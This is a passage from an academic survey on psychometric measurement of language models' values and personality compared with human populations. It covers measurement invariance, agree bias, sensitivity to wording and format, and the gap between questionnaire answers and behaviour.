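Some researchers think the tests themselves are at fault. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance?*, argue that a failed test often reflects arithmetic rather than a difference in understanding. When a country's average is close to the top or bottom of the answer scale, its answers have little room to vary together. For example, if half the people in a country say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate at up to 1. If 95% say yes to one question and half say yes to the other, the highest possible correlation is 0.23, even if everyone understands the questions in the same way. Welzel and colleagues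 conclude that a better check on a measure of values is whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already handle the arithmetic problem. These models treat each answer as a coarse reading of a continuous response, so they can detect a strong underlying relation even when most people choose the top option. They also reject Welzel and colleagues' claim that a values index is formative, meaning that its items define the value instead of being effects of it. A cost-of-living index is formative because rents and food prices both belong in it whether or not they rise together. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theoretical argument for treating values this way, and object that Welzel and colleagues ignore how much harder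 it makes validation.

Their last objection is that correlating the index with outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. If people in every country held the same values, but the questions were easier to agree with in richer countries, the index would correlate with democracy only because richer countries tend to be more democratic. Welzel's side replied in *Against the Mainstream* that failed invariance tests are an artefact of differing averages, and offered a mathematical proof. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (2025) takes the middle position that invariance is valuable but not strictly necessary for every comparison of group scores.

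Welzel and colleagues raise a valid concern for models, because Model A's average is so close to the top of the scale that its answers would probably fail some tests for arithmetical reasons alone. But their alternative check can't validate a distance between models and people. Suppose we found that models with higher benevolence scores behave more generously. Adding 0.8 to every model's score would leave this correlation unchanged but would change every model's distance from the human population. A correlation with behavior across models is good evidence that the scores carry information about models, but it doesn't show that a model's 5 means the same as a person's 5.

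### Agreeing with opposite statements

The simplest way to check whether respondents are reacting to a questionnaire's content is to include statements with opposite meanings. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) did this with a 50-item personality questionnaire that more than a million people had answered online. They defined agree bias as the average score on statements in favour of a trait minus the average reverse-scored result on statements against it. It is 0 for a consistent respondent and 4 for one who strongly agrees with everything. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

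A much larger study followed in June 2026. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. The questionnaire measures the Big Five, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Forward items point towards a trait ("I worry about things" for neuroticism) and reverse items point away from it ("I keep my cool"). The study describes the answer x of a respondent to an item as

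x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε,

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, and k is 1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse one. The response bias b is the respondent's tendency to choose higher or lower numbers whatever the item is about. In terms of the factor model, b shifts all the intercepts of one respondent by the same amount.

A respondent's expected average is θ + b on forward items and 2m − θ + b on reverse items. The trait θ shifts the two averages in opposite directions and the bias b shifts them in the same direction, so their correlation ρ across respondents is negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. The share of the variation between respondents that is due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

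Among people, ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the five traits, so bias accounted for 9% to 16% of the variation. Among models, ρ ranged from 0.61 to 0.81, so bias accounted for 81% to 90%. Five models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Removing the negated items barely changed the correlations, so trouble with words like "not" did not explain the result.

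These percentages describe differences between models, not the share of each model's answer that is bias. Suppose the variance of b is 0.05 in both people and models, while the variance of the trait is 0.35 in people and 0.01 in models. Bias then makes up 12.5% of the variation between people and 83% of the variation between models, although its variance is the same in both. Developers train models towards similar behaviour, so a small variance in the trait is plausible. When comparing models with people, the size of b in points on the scale matters more than its share of the variation.

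By that measure, too, most of the models were more biased than people, but the better ones came close. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had a bias similar to the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Over a wider set of scales, their average bias was 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open models. Among the 46 open models, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. More capable models released since then may well have less bias.

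Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, not values, and they say their findings have yet to be tested in other domains. A tendency to pick high numbers whatever the content should also affect value questionnaires, but its size is hard to predict, since it averaged 0.51 for the risk scales and 0.30 for personality. Some models preferred low numbers instead, so researchers can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model.

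### Questionnaires whose items all point the same way

Every portrait in Schwartz's questionnaire describes someone who holds a value, and none describes someone who rejects it. With k = 1 for every item, the response model reduces to

x = θ + b + ε.

The average of the answers estimates θ + b, the trait plus the bias, and more data from the same items cannot separate the two. A model with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 gets the same score as a person with a trait of 4 and no bias.

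Such a questionnaire will also look more reliable than it is. Suppose trait, bias and noise have variances of 0.15, 0.85 and 1 across models, so that bias makes up 85% of the systematic variation. Any two forward items then correlate at (0.15 + 0.85)/2 = 0.5, and ten of them have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. If five of the items were reversed and rescored in the usual way, each would correlate with a forward item at (0.15 − 0.85)/2 = −0.35, and alpha would drop to 0.22.

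Meyer and colleagues found this pattern in 29 scales and tasks, including choices between gambles. Scales with a higher proportion of reverse items tended to have lower average correlations among their items, and this relationship was stronger for models (a correlation of −0.95) than for people (−0.41). On scales with few or no reverse items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. High internal consistency on Schwartz's questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model has the kind of values the questionnaire measures.

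Bias also affects comparisons of value structure. Each value's score contains the same b, so in this example two unrelated values would correlate at 0.85 across models, apart from noise. A researcher who did not centre the scores might conclude that models have one general value where people have ten.

However, even a large b can leave rankings and centred profiles unchanged, as it did for Model F, provided that b is the same for every value and the scores stay clear of the ends of the scale. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was most stable within a single questionnaire, which supports the assumption of a constant b. That assumption hasn't been tested for value portraits, though, and a model that agrees more readily with portraits of kind people would resemble Model G.

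Adding reversed portraits would help to separate θ from b, but would slightly reduce validity among people, who sometimes misread reversed items. It would not expose every distortion, because reversed items show that a respondent is sensitive to the content, but not why. A model that learned in training to give admirable answers will accept the portrait of a helpful person and reject that of a selfish one. Because its answers are consistent, the method attributes them to the trait, whether or not the model would be helpful in practice.

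### Items that people wrote for people

A questionnaire can also fail because its questions make little sense for a model. Meyer and colleagues give the example of "I like to go to parties". Several of Schwartz's portraits have the same problem because they describe people who want wealth or a safe home, and a model has neither.

*Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Big Five questions measure the same thing in models as in people, using 244 models from 49 families. The original items did not describe models adequately, but items adapted for models did. Even so, differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits also merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92 between them. Comparing models before and after alignment training suggested that the training moved scores towards socially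 desirable traits, and social desirability may be part of what the four merged traits have in common.

The 3% is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because if developers train all models to be agreeable, a valid test of agreeableness should find little difference between them. The merging of extraversion and conscientiousness is stronger evidence. These traits are largely separate in people, so a questionnaire that can't distinguish them in models isn't measuring the same two traits.

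Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They compare a human test given to a model with a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm, which may show a number although the robot has no pulse. They also warn that average scores close to those of people are very weak evidence of similarity, because a model can get them by giving the same answer to every question. On a balanced questionnaire with five options, such a model scores 3 on every trait after the reverse-worded items are rescored, which is within the range of averages in one human sample (2.89 to 3.66).

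Their proposal suits a researcher who wants to describe models or compare them with one another. It doesn't help measure how far models' values are from people's, because that requires both to answer some questions in common. Even adapting the items, as Zierahn and colleagues did, means people and models no longer answer the same questions. A possible compromise is to keep a core of questions that make sense for both, such as how to act when two values conflict in a described case, and test those for invariance.

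### Whether invariance is the right standard

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, take the opposite view from Sühr and colleagues. They study models that play people with given profiles, and they want to keep the human questionnaires but drop the tests of factor structure and invariance. They argue that it is unreasonable to expect a simulation to pass these tests when human groups often fail them. In one study they cite, a common personality questionnaire reached only configural invariance across cultures. A test that nearly every simulation fails also can't show whether simulations are improving. Bai and colleagues instead check whether a simulated population's traits change with age as people's do.

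A bare pass or fail on a test of measurement invariance is a poor measure of progress. Reporting the size of the differences in loadings and intercepts, and how much they change the measured distance, would be more useful. An intercept difference of 0.05 hardly matters if the distance is 0.9, but a difference of 0.8 could account for most of it.

When questions fail to measure the same thing across human groups, comparisons between those groups are doubtful too, which is why Davidov and colleagues advise against comparing average scores across all 20 countries. These failures don't make a failed comparison with a model any safer. The failures also differ in kind. In the European data, the questions grouped into the same seven values everywhere and had similar loadings, and only the intercepts differed too much. In the models that Sühr and colleagues tested in 2023, the questions did not group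 into the five expected traits. The age curves in Bai and colleagues' method also assume comparable scores, since a curve can have the right shape at the wrong level.

Simulations can pass some of these tests. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini answer four questionnaires as British people of a stated age, gender and ethnicity, and compared its answers with those of about 300 real people per questionnaire. The simulated answers had the intended factor structure in three of the four studies, and configural and metric invariance held consistently. Scalar invariance held for two new scales, which the researchers had developed on simulated answers before testing them on people. However, the distributions and variances of the scores differed markedly between simulated and real respondents. Part of the difference in variance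 may arise because the researchers averaged each simulated person's answers over three differently worded prompts.

These results don't conflict, because invariance makes scores comparable, not equal. Where scalar invariance holds, a gap between the simulated and real averages is easier to interpret as a difference in the trait rather than in how the questionnaire is used. But the result applies only to the personas. When Sühr and colleagues ran models without personas or other prompts meant to produce variation, the answers varied too little to analyse. To test invariance for a model's own values, researchers therefore have to treat many models as a population, as Meyer and colleagues did, and the result may not hold for any individual model.

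## How far the result depends on how the model is asked

Even if a questionnaire measures the same values in people and in a model, a distance calculated from their answers would be of little use if it changed whenever a researcher reworded the questions, or if the model's answers were unrelated to what it does in other tasks.

### Changes that should not matter

In the best-known test of stability, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Developers have since replaced all five models. The prompts varied in whether the options ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" or the reverse, and in whether the model had to give an option's number or its full text.

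Khan and colleagues rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the standard deviation between 15 countries. That standard deviation was 0.114, or about a third of a step on a four-option scale. Every model shifted significantly, often by more than 0.114. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answers further than the typical gap between a country and the international average.

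People also react to the order of options. Survey research cited by Didenko and colleagues found that they tend to favour early options when they read a list and late ones when they hear it. Khan and colleagues did not give people both versions, so their study doesn't show that models are less stable than people. But if all countries answer in the same format, much of its effect cancels when we compare one country with another, though not when we compare a country with a model that reacts to the format differently.

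In another experiment, the same five models judged job applications. GPT-4o had rewritten each of 600 cover letters in two versions, which expressed opposite ends of one of Hofstede's six dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. The researchers varied whether the models compared the two letters or rated them separately, whether they gave reasons first, how many options the scale had, and whether the prompt described a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of change and dimension, 14 produced a significant difference. Asking for reasons had both the largest effect (0.77, on long-term orientation) and the smallest (0.015, on power distance). But a person who has to justify a choice may also choose differently, and perhaps better, so asking for reasons is not a trivial change.

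Didenko and colleagues tested twenty newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 224 scenarios with two defensible options each. They placed the models on two scales, one from obedient to emancipative values (which favour personal choice and equality) and one from sacred to secular values. The order of the models changed little at a higher temperature or in Russian instead of English. In five models, turning on step-by-step reasoning left 90% to 97% of the choices unchanged.

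The model's role in the scenario mattered much more. On average, models chose the emancipative or secular option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57% when acting on a user's behalf. Model rankings in different roles correlated at 0.65 on the emancipative scale and 0.35 on the secular one. Perfectly stable models would have reached only about 0.80 and 0.56, because each role had its own scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 changed by no more than 0.12 between roles on either scale, while some others changed by over 0.4.

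Didenko and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the models is fairly stable even when their scores are not. A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but a model's distance to a population depends on its scores. The main run also kept the options in a fixed order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically. A model that preferred second options would therefore look emancipative and secular in every condition, which would make the rankings appear more stable than the underlying values. A pilot that varied the order found no substantial effect, but its records omit the number of scenarios, the models tested and the size of the effects.

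### Averaging over wordings

If different wordings push the answers in different directions, averaging over several wordings should bring the result closer to a stable value. Repeating one wording many times can't do this. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of a score between wordings and σ_r its standard deviation between runs of the same wording. With k wordings and n runs of each, the variance of the average is

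σ_w²/k + σ_r²/(kn).

Suppose σ_w is 0.3 and σ_r is 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Fifty runs of one wording give a standard error of 0.31, almost all of it due to the wording. Splitting the fifty runs evenly across ten wordings reduces it to 0.12. In the running example, Model B's three highest values are only 0.1 apart, so we could learn almost nothing about their order from a single wording.

Evidence from other tasks supports this. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which increasing the number of runs from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. They also cite a comparison at equal cost, in which GPT-4's judgements agreed with people's 62.5% of the time when researchers varied the order of the options and 60.9% of the time when they only repeated the question.

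*Measured or Real?* (2026) measured how reliably a model's results on a school science test show which questions are hard for it. With a single combination of wording, option order and number of examples, the reliability was at most 0.65. Averaged over 32 combinations, it was at least 0.85 for every model that scored above chance. Two models that did no better than guessing reached only about 0.55, because averaging can't create a signal that is absent. Averaging works the same way for questions about values, but these figures may not carry over, because the test questions had correct answers.

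Averaging across wordings removes only the effects that vary between them. If every version is a questionnaire in which respondents describe themselves, the average will precisely measure only how the model answers such questionnaires. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among several ways to measure personality, questionnaires were the most sensitive to wording and a measure based on a model's internal activity was the most stable. But stability alone is a poor reason to choose a method, because a measure that gave every model the same profile would be even more stable.

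### Forced choices and free answers

A model's apparent preferences can disappear when it is offered a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked the same model about every pair of the 11 countries in that analysis. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, some countries again scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in 100% of the comparisons.

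Khan and colleagues infer that the unequal values are largely a product of the forced format. This is partly convincing, because a very slight tendency can decide a forced choice, whereas an exchange rate of ten lives to one suggests a much stronger tendency. But if GPT-4o had no tendency at all, its forced choices should have favoured all the countries about equally once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choices on the grounds that developers train models to sound neutral, and that forced choices reveal associations the neutral answers hide. The neutral answer is a better guide to what GPT-4o will do when it can decline to choose, though the forced answers may be a better guide when it can't. A comparison between people and models should give both the same options, because many people would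 probably also choose "no preference" if they could.

Free answers remove the list of options. *Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) used the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions and found that models matched cultures better when they did not have to choose from fixed answers. But Didenko and colleagues cite one study that found models fairly consistent between multiple-choice and open questions. They also cite a spot check in which GPT-4 favoured neither side in five of six free answers.

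Lee, Yi and colleagues argue in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that multiple-choice questions test whether a model knows about values. They instead identify values such as duty or independence in texts, then compare how often each appears in human and in model writing. Across 12 models and four cultures, this comparison predicted culturally related behaviour better than existing methods. Better prediction is a stronger argument for using free text than a higher alignment score, because a higher score doesn't show that a method is more accurate.

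Measuring values from free answers still requires a way to decide which values each answer expresses. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) applied five automatic scoring methods to the same answers. One method found at least one value in 53% of the texts, while the other four found one in 96% or 97%. The methods agreed with a common reference method on the most prominent value in 31% to 82% of the texts. A distance based on free answers can therefore depend on the scoring method as much as a survey-based distance depends on the answer options.

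### Extending the result to other topics and countries

Khan and colleagues tested whether a model that resembles a country on a few dimensions also resembles it in general. They had the five models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, with 13 countries per model. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six dimensions, then did the same with every smaller set of dimensions. They compared the clusters using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical clusters.

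The agreement was close to chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them, partly because the two sets of clusters then shared most of their data. The published scores of real countries showed the same pattern, so the result reflects Hofstede's dimensions more than the models. The dimensions are meant to capture different things, so closeness on individualism is weak evidence of closeness on anything else.

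The same study used the 180 survey questions to test whether a prompt can make a model answer like people from a named country. With a prompt adapted from earlier research, the models were on average 6.14 times as far from the human populations, in Euclidean distance, as those populations were from one another. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions and their human answers, the average ratio was 1.94, and the best model's was 1.38. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from another country are a better proxy for a population than a model told to imitate it.

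The human figures are probably national averages, which would make this comparison stricter for the models than it appears. With a standard deviation of 0.114 between countries, two national averages typically differ by √2 × 0.114, or about 0.16, on each question. If a citizen's answers scatter around the national average with a standard deviation of 0.3, just under one step, that citizen is 0.3/0.16, or about 1.9 times, as far from their own country as two countries are from each other. A ratio of 1.94 would then be unremarkable for a single respondent. The 6.14 is hard to reconcile with the 0.114 unless the researchers calculated the two on different scales, because picking options at random would give a ratio of only about 2.5.

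### Near-perfect agreement on dilemmas

Even stable answers to a questionnaire may have little to do with conduct. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two using VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 questions based on 3,000 Reddit requests for advice about careers, money, education, relationships and everyday ethics. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions expressing each of Schwartz's ten values, and each question offers four of these actions. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered the questions and the 40-item PVQ. So did 55 people born and living in the United States, who each received about 110 of the dilemmas. The analysis uses the 47 who passed the attention checks.

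Huang and colleagues counted how often each respondent chose each value and correlated the resulting profiles. Every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more, and the average model correlated at 0.99 with the average person. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The researchers conclude that training has given models from different companies and countries nearly the same values.

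The way the options were written could explain much of this agreement. In one dilemma, a separated father plans to take his son to his new partner's house to play on a bouncy castle, and the mother is upset that he did not consult her. She can insist on being consulted about such plans, propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed, focus on how much fun the boy will have, or remind the father of the family's traditions. Proposing a meeting is the most sensible advice, whichever value it represents. If the options for some values are usually more sensible than those for others, all competent advisers will produce similar profiles.

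A simple model shows how strong this effect could be. Let respondent r choose value v with a frequency of

q_v + θ_rv,

where q_v is the general appeal of the options written for that value, and θ_rv is the respondent's own deviation, including chance. Suppose q and θ vary equally across values and the deviations of different people are unrelated. Two people then correlate at 0.5 on average. In the average of 47 people, the deviations largely cancel, so this average correlates at 1/√(1 + 1/47), or 0.99, with a respondent who follows only the general appeal of the options. A model with no priorities of its own could thus match the average person almost perfectly.

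Chance also makes people look more diverse than models, because most of the models answered all 15,000 questions with five differently worded prompts. When people saw the same dilemma twice, with the options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69.4% of the time. But chance alone is unlikely to explain correlations as low as −0.79, so some of the differences between people are probably real.

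The study can't separate the appeal of the options from priorities that everyone shares, since both would raise the general appeal q_v. Researchers could ask independent raters how sensible each action is, then offer only actions with similar ratings. They could also compare respondents by the difference between their profiles, where q_v cancels out because it is the same for everyone. If they correlate the profiles instead, q_v inflates the correlation.

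### Stated and enacted values

Huang and colleagues call the questionnaire profile a respondent's stated values and the profile from the dilemmas the enacted values. These are the correlations between the average profiles:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| People and models, both by questionnaire | 0.91 |
| People and models, both by dilemmas | 0.99 |
| People, questionnaire and dilemmas | 0.41 |
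| Models, questionnaire and dilemmas | 0.32 |

The researchers interpret the last two figures as a gap between knowing and acting that people and models share. But with only ten values, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so neither figure can be distinguished from zero, and the two can't be distinguished from each other.

Another possible explanation for the table is that each method imposed its own profile on whoever took part, for instance because the actions written for benevolence were often less practical than those for other values. This would explain why different respondents measured by the same method agree closely, while the same respondents measured by different methods hardly agree at all. Choosing advice for a stranger from four options is also still answering a survey, so "enacted" is too strong a word for what the dilemmas measure.

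The options expressed the intended values clearly enough to recognise. Two experts identified the action for a given value in 91.3% of a sample of 50 questions, and four models did so in 88.7% of all the questions. Accuracy fell when the prompt told the models to act as a person who strongly holds the value. Gemini's fell the most, by 3.9 points on average. Models can therefore follow a value that the prompt names much more reliably than they can imitate a country. These results don't show which value they would follow without such an instruction.

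### Questionnaires and the texts that models write

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, measured the behaviour of eight open models without using multiple choice. They took 104 real requests, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each model was to produce each reply. People in an earlier study had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and had completed a value questionnaire, so the researchers knew which replies went with which values.

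A model's values ranked similarly on the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking based on the probabilities of replies had correlations of only 0.31 and 0.28 with the questionnaire rankings. In the longer questionnaire, the value each item measures explained 53% of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23% by chance. For the replies, the value being measured explained about 4% of the variation, no more than chance.

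Song and colleagues attribute the orderly questionnaire profiles to items that reveal what they measure. When they asked models whether an item measures a particular value, the average F1 score, which is 1 for perfect recognition, was about 0.7 for the questionnaires and 0.1 for the replies. Personas also affected questionnaire answers and replies differently. On the longer questionnaire, telling a model to answer as, for example, an elderly or right-wing person moved its values in the same direction as in real people in 62 of 80 comparisons, but the shifts were about three times as large as the human differences. For the replies, the direction was right in 40 of 80 comparisons, the rate expected by chance.

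Some of the gap may come from how the study scored replies. It averaged the logarithm of each reply's probability, and longer texts have lower probabilities. The published formula has no correction for length, so a value whose replies were short would rank higher. The description also suggests that a reply counted towards a value whenever the two were strongly correlated in people, positively or negatively. If so, a reply that power-seeking people reject would have raised the score for power. The low correlations show that the two methods disagree, but not that the probabilities are the better guide to a model's priorities.

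*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) addresses the objection that human questionnaires may not suit models. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each one 30 times to 25 models. The answers formed five consistent scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

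The questionnaire scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.09 on average, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as far more guarded. The verbosity scale correlated better, at 0.40, but it barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The human ratings were informative, since people and the judging models agreed at 0.51.

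The scales in this study measure habits of response, not values. A correlation across models can also be low simply because the models behave alike. That is a poor explanation for the guardedness result, because people saw reliable differences in guardedness between the models, yet the questionnaire score correlated with their ratings at −0.14.

Questionnaires can be misleading. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open models established tests of sexism, racism and morality. Most models answered reworded items about as consistently as a sample of 150 Americans, but some models repeated fewer than 30% of their answers when the researchers reversed the answer options. Scores on different tests were related much as they are in people. For example, models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism.

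The test scores were much worse at predicting behaviour. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and give advice on moral dilemmas. Models with lower sexism scores tended to write more gender-biased letters, and models with lower racism scores tended to recommend more unequal neighbourhoods. Morality scores correlated weakly or negatively with the advice the models gave. The researchers suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not. Ability may matter too, because a small model that knows little about a city can hardly send different users to richer and poorer districts. The analysis covers only 12 models, so the exact correlations are uncertain, but a low sexism or racism score clearly does not guarantee fair behaviour.

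Some evidence suggests that models' answers partly agree across formats. Chetvergov and colleagues gave 5,144 situations to 35 configurations of open models. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses in both orders, and wrote their own answers. In the 17 configurations with enough usable data, the models typically chose the response they had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. The relation between ratings and choices met all the study's criteria in ten of these configurations. Models also strongly preferred their own earlier answers to the researchers' alternatives.

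Value profiles were less consistent across ways of asking. The profile from ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the one from choices, but only 0.43 with the one from free answers, and the 0.43 depends on the scoring method. Ratings are therefore some guide to choices in the same situation. A general questionnaire is a weaker guide. Didenko and colleagues report from the same study that the 40-item PVQ had a correlation of just 0.04 with the free answers.

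### Separating a value gap from a measurement gap

When a model's score differs from people's, the model may have different priorities, which is a value gap. It may also react differently to the method, which is a measurement gap. Let d_f be the difference between the model and people on one value when both respond in format f. We can write

d_f = δ + γ_f,

where δ is the average difference over all formats and γ_f is what a particular format adds or subtracts. With a single format, δ and γ_f can't be separated. Here are two invented models and their differences from people on power, in units of the standard deviation between people in each format:

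| | Questionnaire | Choices | Free answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Model J | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Both models have the same average difference from people. Model H differs from people in much the same way in every format, which is good evidence of a value gap. Most of Model J's difference appears only in the questionnaire, so it is mainly a measurement gap. A study that used only the questionnaire would have put Model J more than twice as far from people as Model H.

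STONIC comes close to what is needed because it presents the same situations in every format and reverses the order of the choices, but it had no human participants. VALACT-15K had people and models answer in two formats, but the content of the questions changed along with the format. A study that combined the two would give people and models the same situations as ratings, choices and free answers, with several wordings of each. Human raters would score the free answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. Using language models as judges is risky, since Contreras found that the judges' ratings of responsiveness agreed with the models' own questionnaire scores at 0.53, while human ratings agreed at only 0.18.

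The human participants are essential because a format matters only if it affects people and models differently. Huang and colleagues found that moving from the questionnaire to the dilemmas changed the average profiles of people and models in much the same way. Comparing both in the same format may therefore be safer than the low correlations between formats suggest. Comparing a model's free text with people's questionnaire scores would be much less safe, because the effect of the format would then count as a difference in values.

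Even this design would not detect a bias that affects a model in every format, such as a tendency to give admirable answers whenever a question is clearly about values. Detecting it would also require giving people and models tasks that never mention values, such as writing the reference letters that Jung and colleagues asked for, or dividing a fixed budget between competing projects.

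## Choosing the population and judging what counts as close

Suppose a researcher with a sound questionnaire and stable answers finds that Model B is at a Euclidean distance of 0.89 from population P. To judge whether that is close, we need to compare it with other distances calculated with the same metric from the same questions.

### Three kinds of yardstick

I invented the two distances between countries in this table. The rest follow from the profiles in the running example, assuming the sample from P has 2,000 people and each value has a standard deviation of 1.

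| Comparison | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| One random half of the sample from P and the other half | 0.1 |
| P and a neighbouring country | 0.5 |
| P and Model B | 0.89 |
| P and a typical other country | 1.0 |
| P and a respondent who rates every value at 4 | 1.77 |
| P and a respondent who answers at random | 2.10 |
| P and Model A | 3.05 |

The random halves show how large a distance chance alone produces, so even a perfect imitation of P would rarely score much below 0.1. The distances between countries show that Model B is about as far from P as a foreign population is, but further than a neighbouring one. This comparison depends heavily on which countries the researcher chooses. Zhang and colleagues compared their models' distances with the largest distance between any two nations, which is a lenient test, while Libovický could compare Mistral's distance from Americans with the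 distance between Germany and Czechia.

Constant and random answers show how a respondent with no values would score. Model A is further from P than a random respondent is, although it puts the values in the same order as P does. Under Pearson correlation, Model A would be closer to P than almost any country is. Comparisons like these help us interpret a metric, but we still have to choose which metric to use.

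Published scores can look quite different next to such a baseline. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) gave ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey and compared each model's most common answer with the answers of 50,116 people. To score a question, the paper divides the gap between the two answers by the number of options and subtracts the result from 1. The models' averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, with six of the ten at 0.61 or below.

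If a person chose the second of six options, random answers would score 0.69 on average by this formula, and an answer halfway along the scale would score 0.75. Dividing by the largest possible gap instead gives 0.63 and 0.70. The exact baselines depend on how people answered the whole survey, but six of the models probably did no better than random answers would. Scores this low can arise when a model chooses the opposite end of the scale from most people, so it is worth checking whether the models confused the ends of some scales, such as the one for the value portraits, where 1 means "very much like me".

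Wightman and colleagues calculated how a hypothetical model that always chooses the midpoint would score with different social groups, and found that midpoint answers could not explain their main results. But they also report that some models favour middle options, naming Mistral Large and, in different places, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. These three models had the highest scores, so part of their apparent closeness may come from this preference.

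### When countries agree with each other more than with themselves

Sample size can make a yardstick misleading. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) described each country they studied by the share of people in favour of each of many topics in the World Values Survey. The correlations between countries were all positive, mostly between 0.7 and 0.95. But when they resampled the answers from a single country, the samples correlated with each other at only 0.66 to 0.84. Danes are unlikely to resemble the Dutch more than they resemble other Danes, so the lower correlations within a country probably reflect the size of the samples.

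Small resamples could explain this. Let s be the standard deviation of the true shares across topics, and let p be the share in favour of a topic. Two samples of n people from the same country then correlate at about

r = s² / (s² + v/n),

where v is the average of p(1 − p). If s is 0.2 and the average share is one half, v is 0.21. The correlation is 0.66 for samples of 10 people, 0.83 for samples of 25 and more than 0.99 for samples of 1,000. The comparison between countries used the full national data, which contain much less noise. To be comparable, a split-half yardstick needs samples of the same size as those behind the distance it is meant to interpret.

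Sampling noise also lowers the best score a model can get. If two small samples from one country correlate at 0.66, one such sample should correlate with the full national data at about √0.66, or 0.81. The best models that Rystrøm and colleagues tested reached a rank correlation of only about 0.4, well below 0.81 and below the correlations between most countries. They tested three OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o, and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, all now old. Using prompts in Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, they asked each model to imagine surveying people about a topic, without naming a country. The models' answers varied more between repetitions than the resampled human answers did, so noise explains part of the gap.

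### The order of values that most nations share

Countries' basic values also usually correlate positively. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) collected ratings from 63 nations, using roughly representative samples from 13 nations, schoolteachers from 56 and students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. Security, conformity and achievement were in the middle.

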